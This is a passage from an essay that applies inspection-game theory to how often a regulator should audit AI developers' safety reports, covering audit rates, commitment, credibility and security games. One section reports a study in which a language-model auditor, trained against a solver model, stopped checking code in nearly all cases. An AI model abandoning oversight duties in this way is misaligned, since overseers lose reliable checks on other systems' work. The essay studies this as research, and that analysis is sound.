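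This is more than the 20% that would deter a developer with the average gain of 40 million. If the overseer audited only 20% of reports, half of the developers would misreport. The audit rate depends on the developers who are most tempted, so an overseer that calculates it from the average developer will set it too low. The paradox still holds, because doubling the loss lowers the audit rate to about 13.2% while the same 6.25% of developers misreport. As the differences between developers shrink, the audit rate approaches the original 20%. This is what Tsebelis means when he says that uncertainty about payoffs leaves his equilibrium intact.

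Shares of a population make less sense when only a few companies build the most advanced models, since one sixteenth of a dozen developers is less than one developer. The probability can instead stand for the overseer's uncertainty about a choice the developer has already made. An audit is then just worth its cost when the overseer's estimate is 0.0625. If a former employee's complaint raised the estimate to 0.2, the overseer should audit, because auditing the report would cost it 9 million on average and ignoring the report would cost it 20 million.

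On any of these readings, an overseer should be careful with statistics from past audits, because developers' reporting depends on how often they expect to be audited. If 6% of reports were false last year, the share will be different once the overseer uses that figure to justify auditing less. Chiarini and Marzano (2016) apply Tsebelis's model to tax evasion in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* and likewise warn that interpreting strategic behaviour as probabilities can be tricky.

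### Evidence from crime and from language models

Tsebelis could offer only indirect evidence that penalties have no effect. He cites conflicting studies, some of which found less crime where penalties were heavier and others more. He also quotes Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which judged the evidence too weak to confirm that punishment deters. These findings fit the paradox, but they also fit other explanations. Tsebelis notes that legislatures often raise penalties because crime is rising. This could hide a real deterrent effect in the statistics. He also accepts that a higher penalty may reduce crime until the police respond. For AI developers that report once per model, that period could last several years.

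Experiments can avoid this problem, since the experimenter sets the payoffs and sees what both sides do. The sociologist Heiko Rauhut and others have run inspection games in the laboratory to study the effects of punishments, bonuses and inspectors' incentives. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, built a version of the game from two language models, a solver and an auditor. The solver receives a programming problem and either writes a solution or declines to answer. The auditor receives the problem and the solution, and either writes a single test that should fail if the code has a bug or declines to test. Both start as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers train them in turn with rewards that make some actions more likely and others less. A wrong solution stands in for a misreport, though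 the error need not be deliberate.

The paper's theoretical model has the same equilibrium as the audit game. The solver's probability of behaving well depends only on the auditor's rewards, and the auditor's probability of auditing depends only on the solver's rewards. With the running example's figures, the paper's formulas give a probability of 0.9375 for honesty and 0.2 for an audit. According to the paper, learning systems will not generally settle at this point. The two models adjust gradually to each other, and an improvement in one can weaken the training of the other.

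Something like this happened when the researchers trained both models under one fixed set of rewards. The auditor earned 1 point for exposing a bug, lost 1 for failing a correct solution and lost 2 for writing an invalid test. Just over halfway through training, it declined to test 99.7% of the time. The researchers explain that once correct solutions became common, the auditor had too little reason to keep checking, as an overseer would if every developer seemed honest.

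Their own figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. At the end of this run, 59.8% of the solver's outputs on problems held back from training were still wrong, so there were plenty of bugs to find. The auditor may have stopped largely because good tests were difficult to write and bad ones were heavily penalized. Human auditors could likewise stop looking for lies, even when lies are common, if a regulator punishes them heavily for mistaken accusations and lightly for missed lies.

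The researchers also changed the rewards during training. After each round, a program chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently produced good results. This cut the share of wrong solutions from 61.9% to 28.6%, while training with either of two fixed sets of rewards left it at about 60%. On a separate set of 400 programming-contest problems, the model trained with changing rewards had a 56.75% share of wrong solutions, compared with 84% for a model trained with simple right-or-wrong rewards.

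Much of this improvement came from the solver declining to answer. It was mostly right to decline, since 99% of its solutions failed when the researchers forced it to attempt the contest problems it had declined. But it also solved fewer contest problems than the model trained with simple rewards. Each result comes from a single training run, and no run changed the solver's penalty alone. The study is therefore stronger evidence that an auditor's incentives can collapse than it is evidence that higher penalties fail to deter.

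When nobody can check the answers automatically, the authors propose sending a separate judge every solution the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. This would sometimes expose an auditor that stayed silent to avoid the effort, and it would give every solution a minimum chance of review. They caution that this minimum does not deter bad answers by itself. The solver's penalty must also be large compared with what it gains from a wrong answer, and the judge must condemn wrong answers more often than right ones.

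## What changes when the two sides' payoffs are not zero-sum?

In a zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium strategy is also its safest one, and the player loses nothing by announcing it. If the matcher in the original coin game shows heads half the time, it breaks even on average whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent knows the plan. No other plan guarantees the matcher as much. Game theorists call the strategy with the best guaranteed average payoff the maximin strategy. *Mixed Strategies and Strictly vs. Non-Strictly Determined Zero-Sum Games* notes that the guarantee holds against anything the opponent does but not against chance, so the matcher can still lose any single round.

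In other games, some of these properties can hold without the rest. Suppose again that the matcher's prize for two heads rises from 1 to 7. If the opponent pays the 7, the game is still zero-sum, and the matcher should show heads one fifth of the time, which earns it 0.6 on average whatever the opponent does.

If a sponsor pays the extra 6 instead, the opponent's payoffs don't change, so in equilibrium the matcher shows heads half the time. It still earns 0.6 on average, but only if the opponent shows heads one fifth of the time. If the opponent switches to tails, the matcher earns 0 on average. The matcher's safest strategy is still to show heads one fifth of the time, which is no longer its equilibrium strategy. The matcher can do better by announcing that it will show heads 49% of the time. If the opponent believes this, its best response is always to show heads, and the matcher earns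 2.92 on average.

### Why audits of AI developers are not zero-sum

In the running example, the overseer and the developer have opposed interests in a misreport that nobody audits, since the developer gains 40 million and the overseer loses 100 million. But both sides lose when an audit catches a misreport. Auditing an honest report costs the overseer 5 million and gains the developer nothing.

Fines can make the game look closer to zero-sum, because the overseer may receive what the developer pays. But a caught developer usually loses more than the fine. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, a caught operator also has to remove the data properly, which makes its model less useful without benefiting the auditor. Akira Okada notes in his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book that false alarms also hurt both sides.

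Zero-sum models suit the narrower problem of detecting a violation already under way, because inspectors want to find it as early as possible and the violator wants to hide it as long as possible. Avenhaus and Krieger treat this contest as zero-sum. Their model could describe a search for a training run that inspectors already believe somebody is hiding, but it cannot give a deterrence rate.

### The cost of assuming pure opposition

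If the overseer treats the developer as a pure opponent, it assumes the developer will always do whatever is worst for the overseer. A misreport is worse for the overseer than an honest report whether or not it audits, so it expects every report to be false and audits them all. This is its maximin strategy because it limits the overseer's loss to 25 million per report. If it audited only 90% of reports, a developer that always misreported would cost it an average of 32.5 million per report.

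The real developer, however, wants to make money, not to harm the overseer, and it will report honestly if the overseer audits slightly more than one report in five. Auditing all of 100 honest reports costs 500 million, while auditing one in five costs 100 million. Spending the other 400 million doesn't make the developer more honest, but it gives the overseer a larger margin for error in estimating the developer's payoffs.

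A zero-sum calculation can still give the right audit rate if it uses the developer's payoffs instead of the overseer's. In this calculation, the overseer pretends that it loses exactly what the developer gains, and follows a minimax strategy by choosing the audit rate that minimizes the developer's best average payoff. With audit probability *p*, the developer can get 0 from honesty or an average of 40 − 200*p* from misreporting. The better of these is never below 0, and it equals 0 at any audit rate of at least 0.2. The lowest such rate, 0.2, is the deterrence rate.

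In a zero-sum game, the strategy that best protects a player is also the one that most restricts its opponent. In the running example, which is not zero-sum, the overseer protects itself best by auditing every report, but auditing 20% of them is enough to remove the developer's gain from misreporting.

### Dresher's game with one audit and two reports

Early inspection games were zero-sum. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* describes a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler, a model that Dresher and Maschler studied in the 1960s. The model can also describe a developer that files two reports in a year and an overseer that can audit only one. The developer will misreport at most once, and it can see whether the overseer has already used its audit.

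The developer gains 1 from an undetected misreport and loses 1 from a detected one. The overseer's payoffs are the negatives of these. The table gives the overseer's payoff for each pair of choices about the first report.

| | Developer reports honestly | Developer misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits the first report | −1 | +1 |
| Overseer saves its audit | 0 | −1 |

The top-left payoff is −1 because an overseer that audits an honest first report has no audit left, so the developer can safely misreport the second time. If the overseer saves its audit and the first report is honest, it can audit the second report, so the developer will be honest again.

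Let *x* be the probability that the overseer audits the first report. A developer that reports honestly at first earns *x* on average, since it can misreport later only if the overseer has used its audit. A developer that misreports immediately earns (1 − *x*) − *x* on average. These payoffs are equal when *x* is 1/3.

Let *y* be the probability that the developer misreports the first time. Auditing earns the overseer *y* − (1 − *y*) and saving the audit earns it −*y*. These are equal when *y* is also 1/3, and the overseer then loses 1/3 on average.

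Von Stengel's Theorem 1 solves the zero-sum game for any number of periods, inspections and intended violations. Suppose the overseer can audit one of *n* reports, and a caught misreport costs the developer *b* times what an undetected one would earn. The overseer should then audit each report except the last with probability 1/(*n* + *b*), and the last with probability (1 + *b*)/(*n* + *b*). A developer that intends one misreport can expect to earn (*n* − 1)/(*n* + *b*) times the value of an undetected one.

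Suppose an overseer can audit one of California's quarterly assessments of internal risks each year, and the developer would gain 40 million from an undetected misreport or lose 160 million if caught. The overseer's best strategy is to audit each of the first three assessments with probability 1/8 and the fourth with probability 5/8. The developer can still expect to earn 15 million from a misreport. One audit for four reports is an average rate of 25%, above the 20% needed for deterrence, but the developer can wait to misreport until the overseer has used its audit.

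The overseer could instead decide at random each quarter whether to audit, with a probability slightly above 20%. It would then carry out only a little over 0.8 audits a year on average, and misreporting would never be worthwhile for the developer. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could use a public random draw in this way to set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number. But the overseer would have to carry out two or more audits in about 18% of years, so it would need access to extra staff.

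An overseer usually doesn't know whether a developer got away with a misreport last quarter. In von Stengel's model the overseer doesn't need to know, because the best inspection probabilities are the same however many violations have already succeeded or are still to come. He proves that this holds only if the penalty for each violation is a fixed multiple of its reward. A fine capped at $1 million doesn't meet this condition, since it becomes a smaller multiple as the developer's gain grows.

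### When catching a misreport is still a loss

In Dresher's version, the overseer gains as much from catching a misreport as it loses from missing one. In von Stengel's second version, which follows a 1966 proposal by Maschler, the overseer loses even when it catches a misreport, but only a fraction of what it loses when it misses one.

Suppose this fraction is one half. In the table, the overseer's +1 for a caught misreport becomes −0.5, while the developer's payoffs stay the same. The overseer still audits the first report with probability 1/3, but the developer misreports the first time with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. The overseer's average loss rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

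The audit probability doesn't change because it keeps the developer indifferent, and the developer's payoffs haven't changed. The developer's probability of misreporting early does change because it has to keep the overseer indifferent between using its audit now and saving it. Auditing an honest first report still wastes an audit that would have prevented a loss of 1 later. But catching a misreport now improves the overseer's payoff from −1 to only −0.5, rather than to +1. The overseer is therefore willing to audit a first report only if the report is more likely to be false than before. The overseer's loss rises with the probability of an early misreport because, if it saves its audit, it loses 1 whenever the first report is false.

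Over the whole year, the probability of a caught misreport rises from 1/9 to 2/9 and that of an undetected one from 4/9 to 5/9. The developer's average payoff is 1/3 in both versions, so it gains nothing. Misreports increase only because the overseer benefits less from catching one. A regulator that politicians blame for every scandal it uncovers could therefore see more misreporting even if it audits as often as before.

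Von Stengel's Theorem 3 extends the result to any number of periods and inspections. He solves two zero-sum games, one for each side's payoffs, and each side plays its minimax strategy from the game built on the other's payoffs. The overseer did the same earlier when it used the developer's figures to find the 20% rate.

### Developers that share some of the overseer's interests

A developer may suffer if its model causes harm, for example because victims sue it. In the running example, an undetected misreport causes average harm of 100 million. If the developer bears 15 million of this, its gain from an undetected misreport falls from 40 million to 25 million, and its deterrence rate falls to 25/185, or about 0.135.

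A developer may also benefit from passing an audit. Suppose banks and hospitals prefer models whose reports have passed one, and this preference is worth 50 million to the developer. Honest reporting then earns it 50*p* on average, while a misreport still earns 40 − 200*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 40/250 = 0.16, which is the deterrence rate.

If an audit exposes only half of false reports, some dishonest developers will also benefit from passing. The deterrence rate is then 0.32, compared with 0.4 if passing has no value. A certificate that every developer receives regardless of what the auditor finds would not lower this rate.

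The deterrence rate also depends on the cost of preparing a report. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models an AI system that submits its reasoning for a possible audit, and includes the costs of writing both honest and misleading submissions. If a convincing false report costs the developer 10 million more than an honest one, the deterrence rate falls from 0.2 to 0.15. If an honest report costs 10 million more, perhaps because it requires tests that a dishonest developer would skip, the rate rises to 0.25. The paper's final inequality swaps the two costs, but its payoff equations imply the result given here.

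Audits aren't needed to keep a developer honest if it wouldn't benefit from an undetected misreport. In the running example, this would require the developer to bear at least 40 million of the average harm, or a false report to cost at least 40 million more to prepare than an honest one. No reward for passing an audit can achieve this alone, because a developer that expects no audits doesn't expect the reward either.

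Liability may also fall short when the harm is rare and very large. Suppose the average harm of 100 million comes from a 1% chance of a disaster costing 10 billion. Even if the law made a developer liable for all the damage, one with assets of 1 billion could lose at most 1 billion, or 10 million on average. Its deterrence rate would be 30/190, or about 0.158. Liability would therefore reduce the number of audits needed, but some would still be necessary.

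### When competition raises the gain

Competition can push the developer's interests in the opposite direction. A company that wants to stay ahead of a rival may count the rival's losses as its own gains. If an early release takes 20 million in sales from the rival, and the developer values that loss as much as 20 million in extra profit, its gain from misreporting rises to 60 million. The deterrence rate is then 60/220, or about 0.27.

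Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that a two-player game becomes zero-sum if each player cares only about the difference between their payoffs. Two developers in a race could therefore have completely opposed interests, even though each shares some interests with the overseer.

Fear that a rival will misreport can have a similar effect. Suppose an honest developer loses 20 million when its rival misreports and releases early, while the other payoffs stay the same. Misreporting is now unattractive only if it earns less than −20 million, so the deterrence rate rises from 0.2 to 60/200, or 0.3.

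This creates a problem for an overseer that audits 25% of reports. At that rate, a misreport earns the developer −10 million on average. Honesty earns it 0 if its rival is honest and −20 million if its rival misreports. So if both developers report honestly, or both misreport, neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. The overseer could rule out mutual misreporting by raising its audit rate above 30%, which would cost about 0.25 million more per report. It might also convince each developer that its rival faces the same audits.

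### Holler's objection to mixed equilibria

In the sponsored coin game, it is unclear why the matcher would choose its equilibrium strategy. The matcher earns 0.6 on average in equilibrium, but its safest strategy guarantees the same average whatever the opponent does. The economist Manfred Holler raised this doubt about equilibrium in 1990 in *The unprofitability of mixed-strategy equilibria in two-person games*.

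*Mixed Strategies and Expected Utility* (Holler and Klose-Ullmann, 2020) considers maximin strategies in the inspection game. If the players' maximin and equilibrium strategies are both mixed, they give the same payoffs. The two strategies usually have different probabilities, because a player's maximin strategy depends only on its own payoffs, while its equilibrium strategy depends only on the other player's.

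Holler (1993), in *Fighting pollution when decisions are strategic*, studies a game between a polluter and the police in which a policy-maker can change the payoffs. He finds that a policy's effectiveness may depend on whether the players use equilibrium or maximin strategies. In equilibrium, a larger fine changes how often the police inspect, but if both sides play mixed maximin strategies, it changes how often the polluter pollutes.

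If the overseer in the two-report game still loses 0.5 when it catches a misreport, then in equilibrium it audits the first report with probability 1/3 and loses 2/3 on average. Its safest strategy is to audit the first report with probability 2/3, which gives the same average loss whatever the developer does. Von Stengel proves that the safest inspection rate is higher than the equilibrium rate throughout his non-zero-sum model.

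The usual reply is that a pair of safe strategies may not be stable. If the developer knows that the overseer will audit the first report with probability 2/3, the developer's best response is to report honestly at first and misreport once the overseer has used its audit. This earns the developer 2/3 on average, twice its equilibrium payoff. But if the developer always reports honestly at first, the overseer does better by saving its audit for the second report. The equilibrium probabilities are the only ones that give neither side a reason to change.

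For the overseer in the running example, the objection fails for a simpler reason. The overseer's safest strategy is to audit every report, but this only guarantees a loss of at most 25 million, while its average loss in equilibrium is 6.25 million. The objection is stronger for the developer, which is guaranteed a payoff of 0 if it reports honestly. Its average payoff in equilibrium is also 0, so a cautious developer has no reason to risk a misreport.

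If both sides play safe, the developer is honest and the overseer audits every report at a cost of 5 million. The overseer is then better off than in equilibrium, and the developer is no worse off. But the overseer would again be tempted to stop auditing.

According to Hargreaves Heap and Seven, John Harsanyi defended the cautious maximin strategy as the rational choice in games where it yields as much as equilibrium, and Robert Aumann and Maschler leaned the same way. Aumann later wrote that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies."

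Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that two cautious players, who both play maximin, can each do strictly better than two equilibrium players. In one of their games, with three actions for each side, each player earns 6.125 if both play maximin and 5.75 in the game's only equilibrium. When each side has only two actions, two cautious players may both do better than in one equilibrium, but they cannot both do better than in every equilibrium. A real developer has more than two actions, since it can leave out bad results or invent good ones. But across all the symmetric games with three ranked actions that they examined, neither approach came out ahead on balance.

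Maximin also requires less information, because a player needs to know only its own payoffs. This could appeal to an overseer that cannot estimate what a developer would gain from misreporting. In the running example, however, ignoring the developer's payoffs means auditing every report.

Experiments do not settle which strategy people use. Hargreaves Heap and Seven cite a 2002 study by Morgan and Sefton in which participants sometimes favoured maximin and sometimes the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues' review reports that higher punishments reduce inspections in laboratory inspection games, as the equilibrium predicts. Maximin does not explain this, because the punishment isn't part of the inspector's payoffs. But the equilibrium doesn't fully describe offenders' behaviour, because they respond to punishments more than it predicts.

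An overseer can avoid much of this dispute if developers believe it will audit at slightly above the deterrence rate, because honesty is then both a developer's best response and its safest strategy.

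## How much does it help to announce the audit rate and be bound by it?

In the running example, an overseer loses an average of 1 million per report if it announces its audit rate and convinces developers that it will keep to it, compared with 6.25 million without commitment. The overseer achieves this without auditing more often.

*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) introduced the idea of an inspector committing to an announced strategy. In its game, one player has promised to perform a duty and an inspector occasionally checks. The inspector may announce its mixed strategy in advance, but the other player cannot openly threaten to break its promise. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. It is a kind of Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it.

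A developer would also gain from committing first if it could. If it credibly announced that it would misreport 6% of the time, audits would not be worth their cost, so the overseer would stop auditing and the developer would earn 2.4 million per report on average. But a company could hardly make this announcement, because it would be publishing a plan to break the law.

Various international safeguards systems rely on inspector leadership, according to *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992). In the paper's model, the inspector announces its whole test procedure, including which measurements will raise an alarm, and the other side then decides whether to comply.

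### Why an indifferent developer tells the truth

Von Stengel's Proposition 1 applies to any game in which each side has two actions and the players' preferences run in a cycle, as in the running example. The overseer commits to the same audit probability it would use in equilibrium, and the developer responds by always reporting honestly. Compared with equilibrium, the overseer does better and the developer does equally well.

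At an audit rate of 0.2, an honest report costs the overseer 0.2 × 5 = 1 million on average, and a misreport costs it 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 100 = 85 million. With commitment, the 6.25% of reports that would otherwise be false become honest. Each of these saves the overseer 85 − 1 = 84 million, so the average saving across all reports is 0.0625 × 84 = 5.25 million per report.

At an audit rate of exactly 0.2, the developer is always honest, even though a misreport would pay it just as well. Von Stengel explains that the overseer could always break the tie. If developers misreported at 0.2, the overseer would announce a slightly higher rate. At 0.201, a misreport loses the developer 0.2 million on average, and auditing costs the overseer 1.005 million per report instead of 1 million. But 0.2005 would be cheaper, and 0.2001 cheaper still, so the overseer would have no best rate to announce. An equilibrium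 therefore exists only if developers are honest at exactly 0.2. Maschler assumed that an indifferent player would choose the action that is better for the other side, and noted that a slightly higher rate would achieve almost the same result without this assumption.

A real overseer shouldn't rely on a developer to report honestly when misreporting would pay just as well. At an audit rate of 0.21, a misreport loses the developer 2 million on average, and the extra audits cost the overseer only 0.05 million per report.

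The proposition also requires the overseer to prefer honest reports at the announced rate. An overseer that keeps the fines and bears little of the harm might prefer misreports. Suppose it gains 50 million from each misreport it catches and loses only 1 million from each one it misses. If it announces a rate just below 0.2, every developer misreports, and the overseer earns an average of about 9.2 million per report. Commitment would then harm the public, because the overseer would use it to encourage misreporting.

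### When the audits run out

Announcing a rate does not help once the overseer has no audits left. In the earlier game with two reports and one audit, suppose again that the overseer loses 1 when it misses a misreport and 0.5 when it catches one. Without commitment, it audits the first report with probability 1/3 and loses 2/3 on average.

Under von Stengel's Theorem 5, the overseer commits to the same probability of 1/3, and the developer reports honestly as long as the overseer still has its audit. With probability 1/3, the overseer uses its audit on the honest first report, and the developer then misreports. Otherwise the overseer can audit the second report, so the developer reports honestly again. The overseer's average loss is therefore 1/3, half of what it was.

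The overseer in this game never catches a misreport, so the 0.5 it would lose by catching one no longer affects its payoff. A regulator that politicians blame for every scandal it uncovers therefore does as well as one they praise. In Dresher's zero-sum version, where the overseer gains 1 from catching a misreport, it loses 1/3 whether or not it announces its plan.

The misreports that remain can still be expensive. The overseer that can audit one of California's four quarterly assessments each year may face a developer that would misreport at most once. Under the best plan for a single audit, the overseer has a 3/8 chance of using it before the last quarter, and the developer can then misreport safely in a later quarter. At 100 million per missed misreport, the average harm is 37.5 million a year, on top of 5 million for the audit. The separate quarterly draws suggested earlier would prevent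 this harm at an average audit cost of about 4 million a year.

### The cost of announcing too low a rate

An overseer that commits to an audit rate loses much more if it sets the rate slightly too low. It loses 1.05 million per report if it announces 21%, but 85.75 million if it announces 19%, because every developer then misreports. Without commitment it would lose 6.25 million, because it could respond by auditing more.

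A binding minimum is therefore safer than a fixed rate. Suppose a law requires the overseer to audit at least 15% of reports but lets it audit more. Developers know that the overseer would audit more if many of them misreported, so the game returns to its usual equilibrium, in which the overseer audits 20% of reports and the loss is 6.25 million. If the rate were fixed at 15%, every developer would misreport. A minimum above 20% deters misreporting as well as a fixed rate at the same level.

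The overseer will rarely know exactly how much a developer would gain. Suppose the gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 million and 60 million, and the loss from getting caught is still 160 million. The deterrence rate is then about 0.111 for the lowest gain and 0.273 (60/220) for the highest. The table shows the results at different announced rates.

| Announced audit rate | Share of developers that misreport | Overseer's average loss per report (millions) |
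|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 79% | 70.6 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 43.0 |
| 0.25 | 17% | 14.6 |
| 0.273 | 0% | 1.36 |
| 0.35 | 0% | 1.75 |

Full deterrence costs 1.36 million per honest report. Setting the rate about 8 percentage points higher than necessary costs another 0.39 million, but setting it about 7 points too low costs more than 40 million. The overseer should therefore set the rate above its estimate of what is necessary, with a wider margin the less it knows about the developer's gain.

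Without commitment, the same overseer would audit 26.4% of reports, and the 6.25% of developers with the most to gain would misreport. Its loss would again be 6.25 million. Commitment lets it audit another 0.8 percentage points of reports, which costs about 0.04 million per report and deters all the remaining misreports. An overseer without commitment would never carry out these extra audits, because once every developer reports truthfully, auditing has a cost but no benefit.

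Deterring every developer is not always worth the cost. Suppose one developer in a thousand would gain 640 million from a misreport. Deterring that developer requires an audit rate of 0.8, which raises the cost of auditing from 1.36 million to 4 million per report. At the lower rate, this developer's misreport costs the overseer about 80 million on average, or 0.08 million per report when spread over a thousand reports. The higher rate is worth paying for only if an unaudited misreport by this developer would do more than about 3.6 billion of harm.

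### What makes the announcement believable

Since the overseer could save money by skipping audits, developers will believe its announcement only if something stops it from doing so.

A legislature can require audits by statute, as Illinois does with annual audits. But a statute that set an audit probability would be hard to enforce. If a dozen developers file one report each and the overseer audits each with probability 0.2, there is a 7% chance that it audits none of them. After a year without audits, a court could not be sure that the overseer had violated the statute.

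A public lottery lets developers check that a regulator selects reports for audit at the rate it announced. Von Stengel describes an inspector that commits itself with a "roulette wheel" whose probabilities others can verify. An AI regulator could publish a numbered list of reports and select some of them using a random number that neither it nor the developers control. The draw has to come after the filing deadline, because developers that knew they would not be audited could misreport safely. The regulator should also publish which audits it completed. Otherwise it could hold a fair draw and then quietly drop half of the selected reports.

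How the overseer randomly selects reports affects how much money it must set aside. If it receives 100 reports and makes a separate draw for each at 20%, it will average 20 audits but need funds for about 30 to be 99% sure of covering them all. If it instead draws exactly 20 reports, each still has a 20% chance of an audit, and funds for 20 audits are always enough. Yim (2009) studies this problem in *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* and points out that too large a budget ties up resources that could do more good elsewhere.

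However, drawing a fixed number of developers to audit works only if they all file before the draw. Otherwise the last ones to file may know that no audits are left, as in the game with a single audit. With only a few developers, the overseer also has to round the number of audits up. Two audits among twelve developers give a rate of 16.7%, which is too low, so the overseer needs three, which give 25%.

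A ring-fenced budget, which the overseer can spend only on audits, removes most of the temptation to skip them. If skipping an audit saved the overseer only 0.5 million instead of 5 million, because it could not spend the rest on anything else, the equilibrium share of misreports would fall from 6.25% to 0.625% even without an announcement. The public would still pay the full 5 million for each audit. Staff time is harder to ring-fence than money, because a manager can ask auditors to help with another urgent case while the audit budget pays their salaries.

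An overseer without any of these constraints may still keep its promise in order to protect its reputation. Suppose it stops auditing, developers notice after a year, and they never believe its announcements again. The overseer saves 1 million per report in the first year and loses an extra 5.25 million per report in every later year. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the overseer gives a loss next year at least 16% of the weight it gives the same loss now. If developers took five years to notice, that weight would have to be at least about 69%. Publishing audit results promptly therefore makes a promise more credible. Reputation is a weaker safeguard when the officials who save the money expect to leave before anyone notices.

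### Acting on what an audit finds

Developers must also believe that the overseer will act on the results. An overseer that finds a misreport may face pressure to let a popular model stay on the market, or want to avoid a long court case. If it acts on only half of the misreports it finds, and developers keep their gains in the other cases, its audits deter no better than audits that miss half of all misreports.

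Failing to act can do more damage than failing to commit to an audit rate. For example, suppose an overseer must approve each model before release. It gains 50 million from approving an honestly reported model and loses 100 million from approving a misreported one. The developer earns 30 million from an approved honest report and 40 million from an approved misreport. Both get 0 if the overseer refuses. Without audits, the developer would misreport, so the overseer refuses every model and neither side gains anything.

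Now suppose the overseer can audit a report for 5 million before deciding, and refuses the model if the audit shows the report is false. The two sides can then cooperate even if the overseer doesn't commit to an audit rate. In equilibrium, the overseer audits 25% of reports and developers misreport 5% of the time. The overseer earns 42.5 million on average and the developer earns 30 million. If the overseer could also commit to its audit rate, it would earn 48.75 million. But if it gave in to pressure and approved models regardless of the results, audits would be worthless and both sides would again earn 0.

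In this example, most of the benefit comes from being able to audit and refuse approval, and committing to an audit rate adds less. Refusing is also in the overseer's interest once it knows a report is false, but imposing a fine after the model's release may cost the overseer money without undoing any harm. A rule that automatically suspends a model's approval after a failed audit could make the consequences more credible.

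### When developers cannot see the audit rate

An audit rate deters developers only if they believe it. If the overseer audits 25% of reports but developers think it audits 10%, they will all misreport, and the overseer will lose 81.25 million per report. Developers would eventually learn the true rate, but a developer that files one report a year would wait four years on average for its first audit.

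*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) examines what a defender should do when it doesn't know whether its opponent can observe its strategy. In a security game, a defender has limited resources to protect a set of targets, and an attacker chooses which one to attack. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used such a model to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used another to assign marshals to flights. Both models assume that attackers watch the defender before they act.

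The paper proves that the best strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy of the game in which the attacker sees nothing, provided that a patrol which can protect several targets can also protect any smaller selection of them. The defender can then use the same strategy whether or not the attacker can observe it. This condition holds at the airport, where each patrol covers one place, but not for air marshals, who have to fly out and back and cannot leave one of the flights unprotected. In the paper's experiments, the best strategy to commit to was still almost always an equilibrium strategy when the condition failed.

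When an attacker could strike several targets at once, the defender's best plan to announce often differed from its best plan when the attacker couldn't observe it. A developer can do the equivalent by understating a model's training compute, leaving out a bad test result and hiding an incident, all in the same year. An overseer that divides its auditors between these kinds of report therefore can't assume that the best plan to announce is also the best one to follow when developers can't observe the plan.

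In the running example, which has one kind of report, the deterrence rate is 0.2 whether or not developers can see it. Auditing above this rate isn't an equilibrium strategy. But if developers keep misreporting 6.25% of the time, doing so doesn't increase the overseer's loss, which is then 6.25 million per report at any audit rate.

A developer also needs less information when it can observe the audit rate. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a follower (here, the developer) who sees the leader's strategy needs to know nothing about the leader's payoffs. If the developer can't see the rate, it has to estimate what audits and missed misreports are worth to the overseer before it can predict the rate. The overseer needs to estimate the developer's payoffs either way.

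### Security games for AI oversight

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using security games to oversee AI. The paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas and reports no experiments. It suggests three uses: choosing which human feedback to check for deliberate corruption before training a model on it, dividing reviewers among fields such as medicine, law and coding, and deciding which models to trust with which tasks.

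Dividing reviewers among fields is the closest of these to auditing developers' reports. Errors may be more common in coding but more harmful in medicine, so an organisation that sends its reviewers wherever it finds the most errors may leave patients exposed to harmful ones. In a security game, the defender weighs how much each additional reviewer would reduce the expected harm in each field, and randomises so that nobody can predict which fields it will check lightly.

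Kim and colleagues accept that attackers won't see the whole audit policy, but they consider it cautious to assume that attackers can, because a policy that works against a well-informed attacker will probably work against others. This reasoning makes sense for an attacker who has already decided to corrupt the data and is only choosing where, but not for a developer deciding whether to misreport at all. An announced rate of 21% costs the overseer 1.05 million per report if developers know about it, but 84.25 million if they believe the rate is 10%.

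The evidence that security games work comes mainly from patrols. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that these systems have saved the US government over $100 million, but the patrols protect airports and flights, which are easy to list and whose layout changes slowly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that AI tasks have no fixed list of targets, that the harm from corrupted feedback is hard to estimate, and that there is little data on how attackers behave. They also propose treating accidental failures as if an attacker had chosen them. This could help an overseer prepare for the worst case, but announcing more audits cannot deter accidental failures, so the extra audits help only by finding them.

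## Which reports should be audited most often?

So far, the overseer has chosen which reports to audit before reading them, so every report has been equally likely to be audited. It can save audits by reading the reports first and auditing only the "low" ones. A developer with a high-risk model gains by reporting "low", but no developer gains by reporting "high" when its model is harmless, so auditing "high" reports deters nobody. Suppose 100 developers file honest reports and 30 of their models are high-risk. Auditing a fifth of all the reports costs 100 million. Auditing a fifth of only the 70 "low" reports costs 70 million and deters misreporting equally well.

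### Costly state verification

Economists call a problem "costly state verification" when one party knows the facts and the other has to pay to learn them. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a firm that raises money from an investor. Only the firm knows how much its project earned, unless someone pays for an audit. The two sides agree in advance which results will lead to an audit and what the firm will pay in each case.

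The firm's payment must be the same for all unaudited results, because otherwise the firm would always report whichever one required the lowest payment. For audited results, the payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than this fixed sum, or the firm would never report them. Townsend shows that, under certain assumptions about risk and audit costs, the best contract requires audits only for results below some level. This resembles an ordinary loan, where the firm either pays a fixed sum or declares bankruptcy and lets outsiders examine its books. The audits target claims of failure because a successful firm would gain by pretending to have failed, whereas an AI developer is tempted to claim that its model is safe.

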